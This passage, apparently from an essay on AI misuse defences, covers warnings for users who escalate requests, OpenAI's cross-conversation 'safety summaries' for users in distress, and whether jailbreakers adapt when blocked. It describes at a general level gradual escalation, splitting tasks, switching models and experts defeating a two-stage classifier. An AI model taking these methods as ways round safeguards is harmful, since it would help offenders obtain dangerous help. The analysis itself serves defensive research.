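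Another difficulty is that intent is often unclear from a transcript. OpenAI may act against people who try to circumvent its safeguards, which covers escalation planned to get round them but not unplanned drift. Since the two are often impossible to tell apart, a warning is a reasonable first response to both. It lets users who drifted know what is prohibited, and makes those who planned the escalation aware that someone may be watching.

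There is little public evidence on whether any of this reduces misuse. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. OpenAI's regular safety reports are due to begin in early 2027, and would be more useful if they included how many people stopped after a first warning, ideally compared with similar users who received none.

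### Helping users in distress

A ban does nothing to help someone whose conversation has drifted towards suicide. ChatGPT directs these users to crisis lines, while OpenAI sends conversations from people planning to hurt others to reviewers who can ban accounts. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes measures meant both to interrupt harmful behaviour and to point people towards help.

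Signs of distress can be spread over several conversations, so considering earlier conversations also helps chatbots support users. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in later chats. In tests on difficult cases that extended across conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% where the danger was to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

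OpenAI's summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes that could affect later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about self-harm or harm to others. It may extend the method to biology and hacking, where the summaries could help connect the parts of a task that a user has split up.

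Offering a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so providers can offer support on weaker evidence than they would need for a ban. But they can do so only if they look for signs of distress. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when some users began losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

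### Do attackers move to whatever is left open?

Researchers disagree about how much users' present behaviour should guide the choice of defences. Creo and colleagues found that real jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversation, and argue that defenders can concentrate on the methods people actually devise instead of preparing for endlessly more sophisticated ones. Cunningham and colleagues instead expect that attackers will typically develop new methods once a defence blocks the old ones. If they are right, gradual escalation may be rare only because easier methods still work.

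In WildChat, users' messages stayed about as toxic and complex as before when ChatGPT's replies became less toxic in June 2023. If many users had responded with subtler or more elaborate requests, toxicity or complexity should have changed. But the users who most wanted prohibited material may have left, and neither measure detects gradual escalation well.

Creo and colleagues' argument for a natural ceiling is weaker. None of their complexity measures followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are unusually common, and they take this as a sign that complexity is bounded. But the exponential and lognormal distributions they tested as alternatives have no upper limit either. The largest differences they found between collections were between two DEF CON hacking events, where conversation lengths differed with an absolute Cliff's delta of 0.45. Different tasks could explain this,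 but it is little evidence that people who try to break models always behave the same way.

Most users also don't need to invent their own jailbreaks. Thousands of the jailbreaks in WildChat were copies of a few prompts, so one skilled person's discovery can change what many others do. Creo and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call the present balance fragile.

Providers' misuse reports support the displacement argument for determined offenders. After being refused, some split up their tasks, asked for something milder or moved to another model. The classifier tests are consistent with this. Expert attackers outside Anthropic's bounty programme got past the two-stage classifier with attacks that worked across the dangerous questions, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

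However, displacement doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a defence. In the GPT-5.4 example, 247 direct requests succeed. If better screening blocked them all and each of the 247 users then tried gradual escalation once, about 61 would succeed at Cisco's multi-turn rate, so this group would still get three-quarters fewer harmful answers. The other 8,753 direct requests had already failed, so better screening gives those users no new reason to switch to escalation. Users who kept trying could erase more of the benefit, so displacement matters most where a few persistent people could do great harm.

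Attacks that are harder to carry out can also produce worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while using two attacks that had worked against the previous classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Forcing an attacker to use such a method makes a successful attack less harmful as well as less likely, though a better method might preserve more of the model's ability.

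The current frequency of gradual escalation is therefore a reasonable guide for common, low-severity misuse, where many people give up or paste in whatever prompt they can find, but a poor one for weapons and serious hacking, where providers have to expect people to adapt. Even there, the known cases mostly show offenders starting new sessions, splitting up tasks and switching models rather than having longer conversations. A provider that already screens replies in context would probably gain more from linking a user's conversations than from adding a specialised detector for gradual escalation.
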